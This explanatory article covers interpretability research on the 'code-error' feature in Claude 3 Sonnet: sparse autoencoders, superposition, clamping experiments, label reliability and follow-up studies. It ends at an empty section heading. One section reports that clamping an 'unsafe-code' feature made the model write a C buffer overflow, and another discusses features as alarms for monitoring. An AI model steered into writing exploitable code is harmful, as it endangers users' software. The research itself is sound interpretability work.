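# The Code-Error Feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

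## What is the code-error feature, and how was it found?

The code-error feature is a direction in the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that it becomes active when the model reads faulty code in Python, C or Scheme, which are quite different programming languages, but did not become active on a typo in English prose. When the researchers changed the feature's strength, the model's predictions of what the code would do also changed. So the feature appears to track an abstract idea, roughly "something is wrong with this program", rather than a particular word or symbol.

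### Tokens, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and is trained to predict the next one. Claude 3 Sonnet is a transformer, a network with a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Some layers also carry information from one token to another, so the vector at a variable name halfway through a program can reflect much of the earlier code, such as what language it is in or which variables exist.

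Single neurons often reveal little about what such a vector contains, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) defines a neuron as one coordinate of a layer. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages by which a browser asks for a web page) and Korean text, so seeing it become active would reveal very little about what the model was reading. Anthropic's plain-language summary of the Claude 3 Sonnet work explains that a concept involves many neurons and a neuron takes part in many concepts.

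The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. In n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but Levine notes that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A model with thousands of dimensions could in principle give millions of concepts a direction each.

When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, the features interfere with one another. Levine's example puts five features into a flat plane by pointing them at the corners of a regular pentagon, so that neighbours are 72° apart. If neighbouring features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the network's vector is the sum of their directions. Measuring that vector along direction 1 gives 1.31 instead of the correct 1, because feature 2 adds 0.31, the cosine of 72°.

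This does little harm as long as few features are present at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with three directions in a plane, 120° apart. If one feature is present at strength t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the correct strengths exactly. If all three features are present at equal strength, their directions cancel to give a zero vector, which is indistinguishable from an input with no features. Superposition therefore suits concepts that are rare and seldom occur together. Many concepts in text seem to fit this description. For example, few sentences involve both Korean grammar and division by zero.

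It is less certain how far real language models work this way. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements, with features settling into pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons, but described it as very unclear what would carry over to real networks. Neurons that mix features don't settle the question either because, as Shi and colleagues point out, two features can lie at right angles and still mix in every neuron if their directions sit at 45° to the neuron axes.

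Bricken and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a small calculation. In their example, a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common features, never present together, each call for a different next token. If the neuron turns on for only one feature, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it turns on for two features without distinguishing between them, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training will therefore favour the mixed neuron, even though the example involves no superposition. So superposition is a reason to search for directions instead of neurons, but any direction found this way still needs its own evidence.

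### The sparse autoencoder

The code-error feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is a feature, and the full set is the autoencoder's dictionary. The autoencoder learns these features without anyone specifying the concepts in advance.

Bricken and colleagues had already used autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, training dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. They chose this method over more powerful algorithms partly because it can handle very large datasets, and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot access.

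Templeton and colleagues first rescaled the vectors from Claude 3 Sonnet so that their average squared length equalled their number of dimensions. The autoencoder then has two layers. The first, the encoder, computes how strongly each feature i is present in a vector x:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of weights, one for each dimension of x, and bᵢ is a single number called the bias. ReLU, the rule from the 120° example, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A feature "fires" when the result is above zero.

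In a two-dimensional toy example, a feature has weights (1, −0.5) and bias −1. For x = (2, 1), the sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the feature fires with activation 0.5. For x = (1, 1), the sum is 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero, so the feature does not fire. The negative bias acts as a threshold that keeps weak or accidental matches from activating the feature.

The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector from the features that fired:

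x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each feature has its own vector dᵢ, which the decoder multiplies by the feature's activation and adds to a fixed vector c. A feature's direction in the model is dᵢ rescaled to length one.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over a very large number of vectors:

L = average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ ]

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a charge for every active feature, in proportion to its strength, and λ sets how heavy the charge is. To return to the toy case, let dᵢ be (1, 0) and c be zero. With the feature silent, the squared error for x = (2, 1) is 4 + 1 = 5. With the feature at 0.5 the reconstruction is (0.5, 0) and the error falls to 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. The feature has removed 1.75 of error at a cost of 0.5λ, so it lowers the loss only if λ is below 3.5. An autoencoder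 under this pressure ends up with features that each account for a good deal when they fire and are silent the rest of the time. (Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5, a figure that has meaning only relative to their rescaling of the vectors.)

The penalty includes ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the decoder vector, because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid nearly all of the penalty by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ huge, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. For the same reason, the researchers define a feature's activation as fᵢ(x) multiplied by this length.

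Because the penalty increases with activation strength, it also pushes down activations that should be high, so the autoencoder systematically underestimates them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* acknowledges this side effect, which the researchers suspected did significant harm to the method.

### Three dictionaries for one layer

The researchers worked on the finetuned version of Claude 3 Sonnet that customers were using at the time, and took their vectors from the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is smaller than the model's internal neuron layers, so training on it takes less compute. It also adds up the output of all earlier layers, so a feature spread over several of them may still appear there as a single feature. The researchers chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract features there, away from both the raw text and the choice of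 the next token.

The researchers trained three autoencoders, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. In all three, fewer than 300 features on average were active at any one token, which is less than 0.03% of the features in the smallest autoencoder. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so the features failed to capture up to 35% of it.

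The larger dictionaries had a higher share of dead features, which the team defined as features that did not fire once in a sample of ten million tokens. About 2% of the features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with some 12 million working features. The code-error feature comes from the smallest dictionary. The autoencoders' training data resembled part of the text from Claude's first stage of training. The data contained no images and none of the question-and-answer dialogues on which Anthropic later finetuned the model.

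The great majority of the features did not correspond to single neurons. The researchers compared a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of these features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

None of these numbers can establish that a given feature's label is accurate. Templeton and colleagues call their training loss a useful proxy and acknowledge that they had no gold-standard test of a dictionary's quality. Shi and colleagues later cited experiments in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Evidence that the code-error feature represents code errors therefore has to come from tests of that feature.

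### How the team found it

The feature's formal name is 1M/1013764. "1M" stands for the dictionary with about one million features, and 1013764 is the feature's number in that dictionary. The number is unrelated to the feature's meaning or importance, and feature 1,013,764 in the 4-million-feature dictionary would have no special connection to this one. People added the description "code error" after seeing what made the feature fire.

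Templeton and colleagues began with fairly simple features, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, then asked whether a model as capable as Claude 3 Sonnet also had more sophisticated ones. They looked in programming contexts because correctness there can be stated precisely and doesn't depend on a reader's interpretation the way sarcasm can. For example, a Python program that divides by zero will fail.

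The search started with a short Python function for adding two numbers, with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt". One feature fired almost continuously on the misspelled name. The team then tried other programming languages and other kinds of mistakes to see what the feature responded to. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Craig Citro identified the feature and led its exploration, with guidance from Joshua Batson.

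The researchers list the code-error feature among those they could find quickly with one or two example texts. Throughout the project, they mainly searched for features by giving the model a prompt about a concept, checking which features fired most strongly on particular tokens, and reading short machine-written labels to get a sense of each one. Often the top features were for punctuation or grammar. The researchers then used several prompts about the concept and some without it, and kept only the features that were active on the first group and inactive on the second.

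The team was looking for a feature of this kind and hand-picked the code-error feature from the million in the dictionary. A search like this can show that a feature exists, but not how common such features are.

The paper came out on 21 May 2024 on Transformer Circuits, a website for Anthropic's interpretability research, and a version followed on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. The account of the code-error feature is the same in both. Anthropic has not released Claude 3 Sonnet's weights, the numbers set during training, so nobody outside the company can rerun the work. Templeton and colleagues also withheld the model's size and left the units off some of their plots, for safety and competitive reasons. Outsiders can read the example texts on which the feature fired, which the team drew from two standard research datasets, but they cannot give the model a new bug and watch what the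 feature does.

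## What does the feature respond to, and what does it ignore?

The feature fired on the misspelled "rihgt", which could mean that it responds to faulty Python, to misspellings anywhere, to misspellings in code, or to errors in code more generally. Templeton and colleagues tried inputs that would distinguish between these explanations.

### From one misspelling to many kinds of error

The faulty addition function, add, appeared in an imitation of Python's interactive interpreter, which runs each command as soon as the user enters it. The line after the definition called add(1, 2), which fails because the variable "rihgt" doesn't exist. Python looks up that name only when it runs the function, so the feature fired on the misspelling before the code could fail and produce an error message.

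To check whether the feature was specific to Python, the team put the same slip into C and Scheme. The faulty expression looks like this in each language:

- Python: `return left + rihgt`
- C: `return left + rihgt;`
- Scheme: `(+ left rihgt)`

The feature also fired in C and Scheme, where the surrounding code differs more. C states the type of each argument and puts the function's body in braces, while Scheme wraps everything in parentheses and writes the plus sign before the numbers. The failure also comes at a different time in C, because the compiler rejects the unknown name while translating the program, before it runs.

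All three programs contain the same misspelling, "rihgt", so a feature for misspellings would have behaved the same way. The team therefore tested "rihgt" in English prose, using a prompt in which a user asks for a simpler version of walking directions that include "turn rihgt". The feature did not fire, so the misspelling alone cannot explain why it fired on the code.

The feature also fired on two Python inputs that contained no typos, so it doesn't respond only to typos in code. One input was `1 / 0`. The other defined a function that prints a message n times, then called it with n set to -1, as `repeat("hello", -1)`.

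The researchers also looked through text from their research datasets on which the feature fired. They found examples of:

- array overflow, where a program goes past the end of a list of values in memory
- asserting something provably false, such as 1==2
- giving a function a string (a piece of text) when it needs an integer
- dividing by zero
- adding a string to an integer
- writing to a null pointer, an address at which no data can be stored
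- exiting with a nonzero code, which is how a program reports that it failed

Several of the published excerpts with the strongest activations contain names that suggest failure, such as thisFunctionCrashes, hahahaICrash and notAValidPythonModule. These are weaker evidence than `1 / 0`, since even someone who cannot program could guess from the names that something will go wrong. A few excerpts don't seem to contain mistakes. A script that ends with `exit 1` is reporting failure on purpose, and a loop that repeats until 0==1 is probably meant to run forever. "Code error" is therefore a slightly loose name for a feature that also fires on deliberate failures.

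### Why this is evidence of abstraction

An abstract feature responds to the same concept in different forms. The inputs above share no word or symbol that is absent from correct code. Division signs and zeros are common in working programs, and `1 / 0` is wrong only because of how it combines them. "rihgt" is wrong because it matches no name defined earlier, and an array overflow is wrong because a position exceeds the array's length. Recognising all of these errors requires information from several tokens and some knowledge of how programs run. Templeton and colleagues concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code.

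Simpler code features responded to fewer programming languages. The researchers found features for basic elements of syntax, which together resembled a code editor's syntax highlighting. They had chosen these features mainly because they fired on Python. Some also fired on Java, a related language, but not on more distant ones such as Haskell. The team suspected that more abstract features would span more languages, but the code-error feature was the only concrete example they had found.

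The code-error feature seems to work across more dissimilar languages than the syntax features did, since Scheme looks about as unlike Python as Haskell does. But the comparison is inexact, because the researchers don't report testing the code-error feature on Haskell or the syntax features on Scheme. Their controlled tests cover three languages, all with the same misspelling in the same small function. The dataset excerpts include other languages, such as C++, but without corrected versions for comparison.

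The published tests also do not rule out that the feature may respond to a collection of memorised patterns without representing errors in general. Division by zero is a stock example in programming lessons, so a model could have memorised `1 / 0` as a pattern that goes with errors. A harder test would hide the zero, for example by setting x to 7 − 7 and then dividing by x. Another would use code whose correctness depends on the language. Adding the string "2" to the number 3 fails in Python, but in JavaScript it gives the string "23". A feature for errors should fire on this code in Python but not in JavaScript.

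Templeton and colleagues ran this kind of test on a different feature, 1M/697189, which fires on the names of functions that add numbers. It fired on a function named "bar" when bar added its two arguments but not when bar multiplied them, although the two definitions differed by a single symbol. When bar called a second function, the feature fired if that function added but not if it multiplied. Testing the code-error feature on similar pairs, in which a working program and a broken one differ by one symbol, would make it much harder to explain the results by memorised patterns.

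### How much does the prose test show?

The main evidence that the feature is specific to code is that it stayed inactive on a typo in prose, but the paper includes only one such prompt. The code prompts imitated a programmer's terminal, whereas the prose prompt gave walking directions in a chat between a user and an assistant, a format missing from the autoencoder's training data. The feature might have stayed inactive because of the chat format, not because the typo was in prose.

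The chat format doesn't seem especially likely to be the explanation, because the researchers found several other features from the same dictionaries that were active across many different chat prompts. Two simple tests would settle the matter, but the paper reports neither. One would present the walking directions as plain text, and the other would put the faulty Python function into a chat. If the feature fired only on the Python function, the chat format could not be the explanation.

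The two typos also have different consequences. A person can follow directions that say "turn rihgt", but a computer cannot run a function that uses an undefined name. A closer prose equivalent of the code error might be an instruction that nobody could follow, such as turning left where the only road goes right. The published test shows that the feature ignored a harmless misspelling, but not how it would respond to contradictions, false statements or descriptions of a program crashing.

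Some other features in the paper respond to more than code. A feature for security vulnerabilities also fires on images of people bypassing security measures, and one for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) fires on images of hidden cameras. The researchers report nothing similar for the code-error feature.

### Does it mean "bug" or "an error message is coming"?

Claude 3 Sonnet learned to predict the next token, and in a terminal session an error message often follows a mistake. A feature that meant "an error message is coming" would help with this, and would fire on most of the inputs above. Such a feature would be less abstract than one that represents bugs, because it would track a common kind of text rather than whether the program is correct.

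The call `repeat("hello", -1)` counts a little against the interpretation that the feature only predicts error messages. Python produces no error here, because the function's loop runs zero times and the program continues without printing anything. If the interpretation were right and the model had predicted this behavior correctly, the feature should not have fired. But the model may have wrongly predicted an error. Many functions reject negative numbers, and Templeton and colleagues describe the call as invalid input.

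Silent logic errors would be a better test. Suppose the add function returned left − right. Then add(1, 2) would return −1 without raising an error, although the function's name makes clear that the answer should be 3. A feature for bugs should fire on this function, but one that anticipates error messages should not. The reverse test would use a correct program that deliberately stops with an error, perhaps because a user entered an impossible date. The researchers don't report either test. The `exit 1` example is closest to the second. The feature fires there, so it may represent something like "this program will fail" rather than "the programmer made a mistake".

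### How reliable is the label?

A feature's label can be wrong because the feature fires when the concept is absent, or because it fails to fire when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" to mean how reliably the concept is present when the feature fires. Sensitivity is how reliably the feature fires when the concept is present. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 tokens, 900 of which are in faulty code, and the whole text contains 9,000 tokens of faulty code. The feature's specificity is 90%, and its sensitivity is 10%.

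To measure specificity, the researchers asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to compare a feature's label with the text on which it fired and give a score from 0 to 3:

- 0: the label is irrelevant to the whole passage
- 1: it is only vaguely related, or related to something that is not near the token where the feature fired
- 2: it is loosely related to that token, or related to the text nearby
- 3: it cleanly identifies the text that activated the feature

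*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports these scores for four simpler features, but not for the code-error feature. The four are the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure, each scored on roughly 1,000 activations. The researchers chose features with straightforward meanings because this made the automatic scoring more reliable.

In all four cases, the strongest activations matched the label well and the weaker ones less well. The transit feature, for instance, activated weakly on instructions about which holes to use when assembling mechanical parts. The researchers suggest that weak activation might reflect low confidence in the model or a response to related ideas, that the autoencoder might separate concepts imperfectly, that other features might interfere, or that the label might be slightly wrong. The code-error feature could well show the same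 decline, but nobody has published the measurement.

Sensitivity was harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept, which the researchers had no way to produce. They did a basic check on the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which fired strongly on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. The paper includes no similar check for code errors. Such a check would be easier in some ways, since a researcher can put known bugs into working programs and run the programs to confirm that they fail.

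In a footnote to the paper, the team writes that they had not established that the feature covers all forms of code error, and that they suspected many features represent different kinds of error. So if the feature does not fire on a program, that is little evidence that the program is correct.

### The objection to naming features by their strongest examples

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that such names give a false sense of security and compares them to calling water "the drowning liquid". Its author estimates by eye from one of the paper's graphs that the Golden Gate Bridge label fits less than 10% of that feature's activations. The other activations are weaker, and in the median case the paper's scoring rates the label as irrelevant.

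According to the post, the code-error feature also fires on many things that are not code errors, so an alarm that shut down an AI system whenever the feature fired would give too many false positives. A higher threshold would reduce these but miss some real errors. This is plausible given how the four simpler features behaved, but the post includes no measurements of the code-error feature itself.

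Templeton and colleagues argue that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour, so the label's accuracy matters most there. They don't expect very weak activations to mean much. They found that rounding activations below a threshold to zero could improve specificity without making the autoencoder's reconstruction much worse.

A commenter on the post proposed weighting each activation by its strength. Suppose a feature fires 100 times, 90 times at strength 0.05 and 10 times at strength 0.9. The 10 strong activations contribute 9 of the 13.5 units of activation, or 67%. A label that fits only the strong activations would then cover most of what the feature adds to the model's reconstructed activity. The commenter also noted that weak activations still have some effect, so a label that ignores them leaves part of the feature unexplained.

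The better measure depends on the purpose. The LessWrong objection is strong if the feature is to be used as an alarm, because every false positive then matters. It is weaker against the claim that Claude 3 Sonnet has a direction related to code errors, because the strong activations are more informative for that claim.

### A similar feature in a smaller model

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more active way to test labels. Its system uses GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, to read ten texts on which a feature fires strongly and propose four explanations. The system then writes new texts to test each explanation, measures whether the feature fires on them, and keeps, revises or rejects the explanation based on the results.

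Feature 5125 in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, resembles the code-error feature. It responds to locks in code, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. It fired on locks in Python, C++ and Java, including ones called "RLock", "mutex" and "synchronized", but not on the sentence "He turned the lock on the door."

As with "rihgt", the feature fires in several programming languages but not on a similar word in prose. The evidence is better in some respects. "Mutex" and "synchronized" have no spelling in common, whereas all the misspelling tests on Claude 3 Sonnet used the same word. The prose example was also an ordinary sentence rather than a chat.

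Han and colleagues also found a label that suggested too much abstraction. A feature in the larger Gemma 2 9B had a label about Java exceptions, which are errors that interrupt a running program. In their tests, it responded mainly to the string "IllegalArgument", which is part of the name of one such exception. An explanation this simple would not work for the code-error feature, because `1 / 0` and `left + rihgt` don't contain the name of any error.

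Han and colleagues also measured something close to sensitivity. They asked a language model to write sentences from a feature's label alone, then counted how many made the feature fire at more than half of its highest activation in the original ten texts. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the same measure on two layers from each of three models. When the sentences were written from the default labels on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such features, between 16% and 38% of them passed that threshold. Some of the rest may have activated the feature more weakly, so the true sensitivity could be higher.

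One failure involved a feature in Gemma 2 9B labeled broadly as web development and programming instructions. A passage about HTML, written to match that label, did not activate the feature at all. He and colleagues then tried a narrower label about the programming language Dart, and the resulting text activated the feature more strongly than any previously recorded example.

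## Does changing the feature change what the model does with code?

The tests so far show when the code-error feature fires, but not whether it affects what the model does. The model might compute a signal about errors that no later layer uses, or the feature might fire alongside a different signal that the model does use. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could respond consistently to something and still have no function.

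How strongly a feature activates can be a poor guide to how much it affects the model's output. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports a test of this on other features, using the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The researchers set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much this changed the model's preference for Sacramento, the right answer, over Albany. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. Across this prompt and one other, the correlation between a feature's activation and its effect was 0.12.

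To test whether the code-error feature influences the model, the team changed the feature's activation while the model was running and looked at the output.

### How clamping works

Clamping is a form of steering that fixes one feature's activation at a chosen value, c. The autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ misses part of the original vector x, so the researchers write x = x̂ + e, where e is the reconstruction error. They recompute x̂ with the feature's activation f(x) replaced by c, add the same e back, and run the later layers on the result.

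The feature originally contributed f(x)d to the reconstruction, where d is its direction, and now it contributes cd. Everything else stays the same, so the new vector is

x' = x + (c − f(x)) d

Without e, the output might change just because the later layers had lost the information that the reconstruction misses.

The researchers give c as a multiple of the feature's highest activation in the autoencoder's training data. Suppose this maximum is 10. Clamping to 3× sets c to 30, so it adds 30d on clean code, where the feature's activation is 0. Clamping to −5× sets c to −50, so at a token where a bug has raised the activation to 8, it adds (−50 − 8)d = −58d.

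The team clamps the feature at every token, not just near a bug. Clamping it to −5× subtracts 50d from a token's vector even where the feature was inactive.

Both settings are outside the feature's observed range. The encoder never produces negative activations, so a negative clamp pushes the vector in the opposite direction. The team usually needed values outside that range to get interesting results. They suspected this was because related features normally fire together, while clamping changes only one. They typically tried values between −10× and 10×. Values as extreme as ±100× usually made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated forever.

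A clamp can weaken a feature in some contexts and strengthen it in others, as Duan (2026) points out in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*. In the example above, clamping to 5 would subtract 3d where the feature is at 8 but add 5d where it is inactive. Clamping to 3× or −5× avoids this problem because each value pushes the feature in the same direction everywhere.

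### Three experiments on one Python function

All three experiments used the imitation Python session from the earlier tests. The first had the correct version of the function:

```
>>> def add(left, right):
...     return left + right
...
>>> add(1, 2)
```

The correct output is 3. With the feature clamped to 3×, the model instead produced an error report ending with `TypeError: unsupported operand type(s) for +: 'int' and 'int'`. Python gives this kind of error when it cannot add two values, such as an integer and a string, but it can always add two integers. The report correctly quoted the line `return left + right` from the code, but said it had failed, in a file called add.py that the session had never mentioned.

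The second experiment used the version with "rihgt". Without steering, the model predicted the error Python would raise, a NameError for the undefined name "rihgt". With the feature clamped to −5×, it predicted 3, the value the function would have returned without the bug.

In the third experiment, the researchers added another `>>>`, which Python prints when it is ready for a new command, to the end of the buggy session. With the feature again at −5×, the model rewrote the function with "right" spelled correctly. Templeton and colleagues call this result "somewhat delicate" because it depends on the details of the prompt, but they still think it points to a deep connection between the feature and the model's understanding of bugs.

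### What do these experiments establish?

Raising the feature made the model predict an error for working code, and lowering it stopped the model from predicting the error that faulty code should have produced. This is good evidence that the feature can influence whether the model predicts that code will fail. General damage to the model would be more likely to produce garbled text than a well-formed error report or the number 3.

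The researchers clamped the addition feature from the previous section to 5× and asked the model for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model answered 3 instead of 2 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. Strongly activating a different code-related feature therefore changed the arithmetic and did not produce an error message.

Each code-error result comes from a single prompt, and the paper gives no success rates. Readers can't tell how many prompts or steering strengths the team tried before choosing the ones it reported. All three experiments use the same small Python function. The feature also fires on bugs in C and Scheme, but the team reports no steering experiments in those languages, so the causal evidence that the feature is abstract is narrower than the evidence from its activations.

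Another limitation is that the experiments clamp the feature to extreme values, so they don't show what the direction does at its normal strength. A closer test would clamp the feature to zero on buggy code, which in the example above means subtracting 8d instead of 58d. If the model still predicted a NameError, it would have to be getting information about the bug from elsewhere, perhaps other error features. The researchers set other features to zero, but they report no such test for the code-error feature.

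The third experiment is also weak evidence that the feature controls an ability to repair code. People who mistype a function in a terminal often retype it, so the model might have done the same without steering. The unsteered output printed beside this result comes from the prompt without the extra `>>>`, so it doesn't show whether steering was needed. A function that adds two numbers is very common in programming lessons, and the model could have produced the correct version from memory. A better test would use an unfamiliar function with a bug that requires more than a spelling correction.

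The first two experiments also don't show whether the feature means "this code has a bug" or "an error message is coming", because changing either kind of feature could make an error message appear or disappear.

### Could a simpler method have found the same direction?

Researchers can also make a steering direction without an autoencoder. They collect some texts that contain a concept and some that don't, then subtract one average activation from the other:

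v = (average x with the concept) − (average x without it)

Adding a multiple of v to the model's activations should then push the model towards the concept. Templeton and colleagues call v a "few-shot" steering vector when it comes from just a few examples. They compared such vectors with features in seven cases, mostly with the same one or two examples they had used to find the feature.

In two cases, gender bias and agreement, the few-shot vector worked about as well as the feature. In the other five (code errors, secrecy, sycophancy, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine), only the feature steered the model usefully. The researchers adjusted the strength of each few-shot vector by hand, raising it when nothing changed and lowering it when the output became nonsense.

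The researchers describe the comparison as qualitative, and it favours features because they included only cases where steering with the feature had already worked. Few-shot vectors are also weak when built from one example on each side, because v then contains every difference between the two texts. For code with "rihgt" and code with "right", this includes the spelling as well as the fact that one program fails. More examples would help average out incidental differences, and the researchers accept that other methods might then match or beat features. They expect the main advantage of features to be that an autoencoder can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for.

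### The unsafe-code feature

In the first two experiments, the code-error feature changed what the model predicted existing code would do. Another feature from the same dictionary, 1M/570621, fires on security vulnerabilities, and the researchers call it the unsafe-code feature. It changed the safety of the code the model wrote.

With this feature clamped to 5×, the model wrote a C program that copied the text "Hello, World!" into newly reserved memory. The copy needed 14 bytes, 13 for the characters and one to mark the end of the string, but the program reserved only 13, so it wrote the last byte outside the reserved space. Attackers can sometimes use this kind of bug, called a buffer overflow, to take control of a program. The model also left out the command that releases the memory afterwards. Without steering, it reserved enough memory and included the command to release it.

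Templeton and colleagues group the code-error feature with the unsafe-code feature and a backdoor feature as "safety-relevant", meaning the features are plausibly connected to ways AI systems could cause harm. They stress that they have not shown any feature to be useful for safety in practice, and that the existence of these features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. Evidence of practical use is especially thin for the code-error feature, because the team does not report using it to make the model write buggy code or to find bugs in real software.

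### How fragile is steering?

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's general findings on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, because outsiders cannot run Claude 3 Sonnet. They used ready-made autoencoders for all 32 layers, each with 32,768 features. For the steering experiments, they generated 70 tokens at a time with a fixed random seed.

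The basic method worked. A coffee feature in layer 18 fired on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Without steering, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. At a steering coefficient of 2, it chose coffee. A coefficient of −2 removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast. (These coefficients are not multiples of a feature's maximum. A coefficient of 0 leaves the model unchanged, whereas clamping to 0× removes the feature.)

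Other features were less predictable:

| Feature | Start of the sentence | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | "My favorite sport is" | baseball | soccer at 1, tennis at 2 |
| Coffee and health | "My favorite drink is" | margarita | coffee at 5, tea and then coffee at 6 and 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | hummingbird | American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

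Steering also worked best in the middle layers, which supports Anthropic's choice of a middle layer for Claude 3 Sonnet. Steering in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, and steering in late layers often had little effect.

Steering also showed that some labels were misleading. Ronge and colleagues found that a feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" also fired on the letters "coff" in "coffin". When they steered it negatively in a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature was supposed to represent exposure to hazards or influential experiences. Suppressing it also removed the word "exposure" from a passage about photography.

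These are selected examples, so they don't show how often steering fails. They also used much smaller autoencoders than Anthropic's and concern everyday topics, not bugs. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does report steering for correct code in Gemma 2. Still, the examples show why success at one strength is limited evidence. Someone who saw only the tennis result at strength 2 wouldn't know that strength 1 leads to soccer. Anthropic published results at only one strength for each code-error experiment.

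Two larger studies measured this kind of inconsistency. In one, Duan steered 300 features in each of four small open models and found that the effects varied with context and that steering disturbed unrelated features. Properties measured before steering partly predicted which features could be steered consistently and with little disruption. Choosing features by these properties made steering more consistent and less disruptive in GPT-2 small, but improved only one of the two in each of the other models. Nobody has published similar measurements for the code-error feature, such as how clamping it affects the model's answers about subjects other than code.

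Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual features, each in many contexts, and recorded how the scores for possible next tokens changed. In Gemma 2 2B, few features shifted the scores in a consistent direction. Features involved in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt had especially inconsistent effects. Features linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more consistent effects, but usually still shifted the scores in several directions.

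A feature for code errors should have different effects depending on the bug, making a NameError more likely after one and a TypeError more likely after another. A fair test of its consistency would therefore count how often the model predicts some kind of failure, rather than check whether the same tokens become more likely each time.

### Do features steer better than simple baselines?

Anthropic's comparison with few-shot vectors favoured features, but a much larger test on other models went against them. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. A language model gave each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2,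 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a method gains nothing by forcing a concept into a response that ignores the question.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning. Autoencoder features did worse than both, and worse than the subtraction method Anthropic had tried. The number of examples may partly explain the difference. Wu and colleagues built each vector from 72 texts with the concept and 72 without it, whereas Anthropic had used one or two.

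Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this test was unfair to autoencoders because it relied on automatically written feature labels. They labelled features in the larger Gemma model using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. A feature got the label "baseball", for example, if it fired often in posts with that tag and rarely in others. After removing features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, they kept up to 50 of the best matches from each site and tuned the steering strength for each feature. They clamped features the same way Anthropic did.

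Steering with these features came close to LoRA, a common form of finetuning that trains a small set of additional weights, and about equaled it on several of the sites. Prompting still did better than steering. Removing the check for likely effects on the output made only a modest difference, so features chosen only for when they fired often worked well for steering too.

This does not fully overturn the earlier result. *AxBench* started with a list of concepts and tested how well each method steered towards them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started with tags and kept only those with a well-matched feature. Their result shows that good features can steer well, but not that an autoencoder will have a good feature for whatever concept a user needs. The code-error feature is closer to their selected features, because researchers picked it by hand and tested its label.

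The dispute also matters less for the code-error feature than it might seem, because Templeton and colleagues wanted to test whether the feature had the effect its label suggests, not to find the best way of controlling the model. Prompting Claude 3 Sonnet to expect a crash might well have produced an error message, but researchers would have learned nothing about the feature from it. Jørgensen and Hansen take a similar view of steering. They describe it as controlled damage to a model, which makes it less useful in products but still a good way for researchers to check what a feature represents.

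## Have similar features been found in other models and dictionaries?

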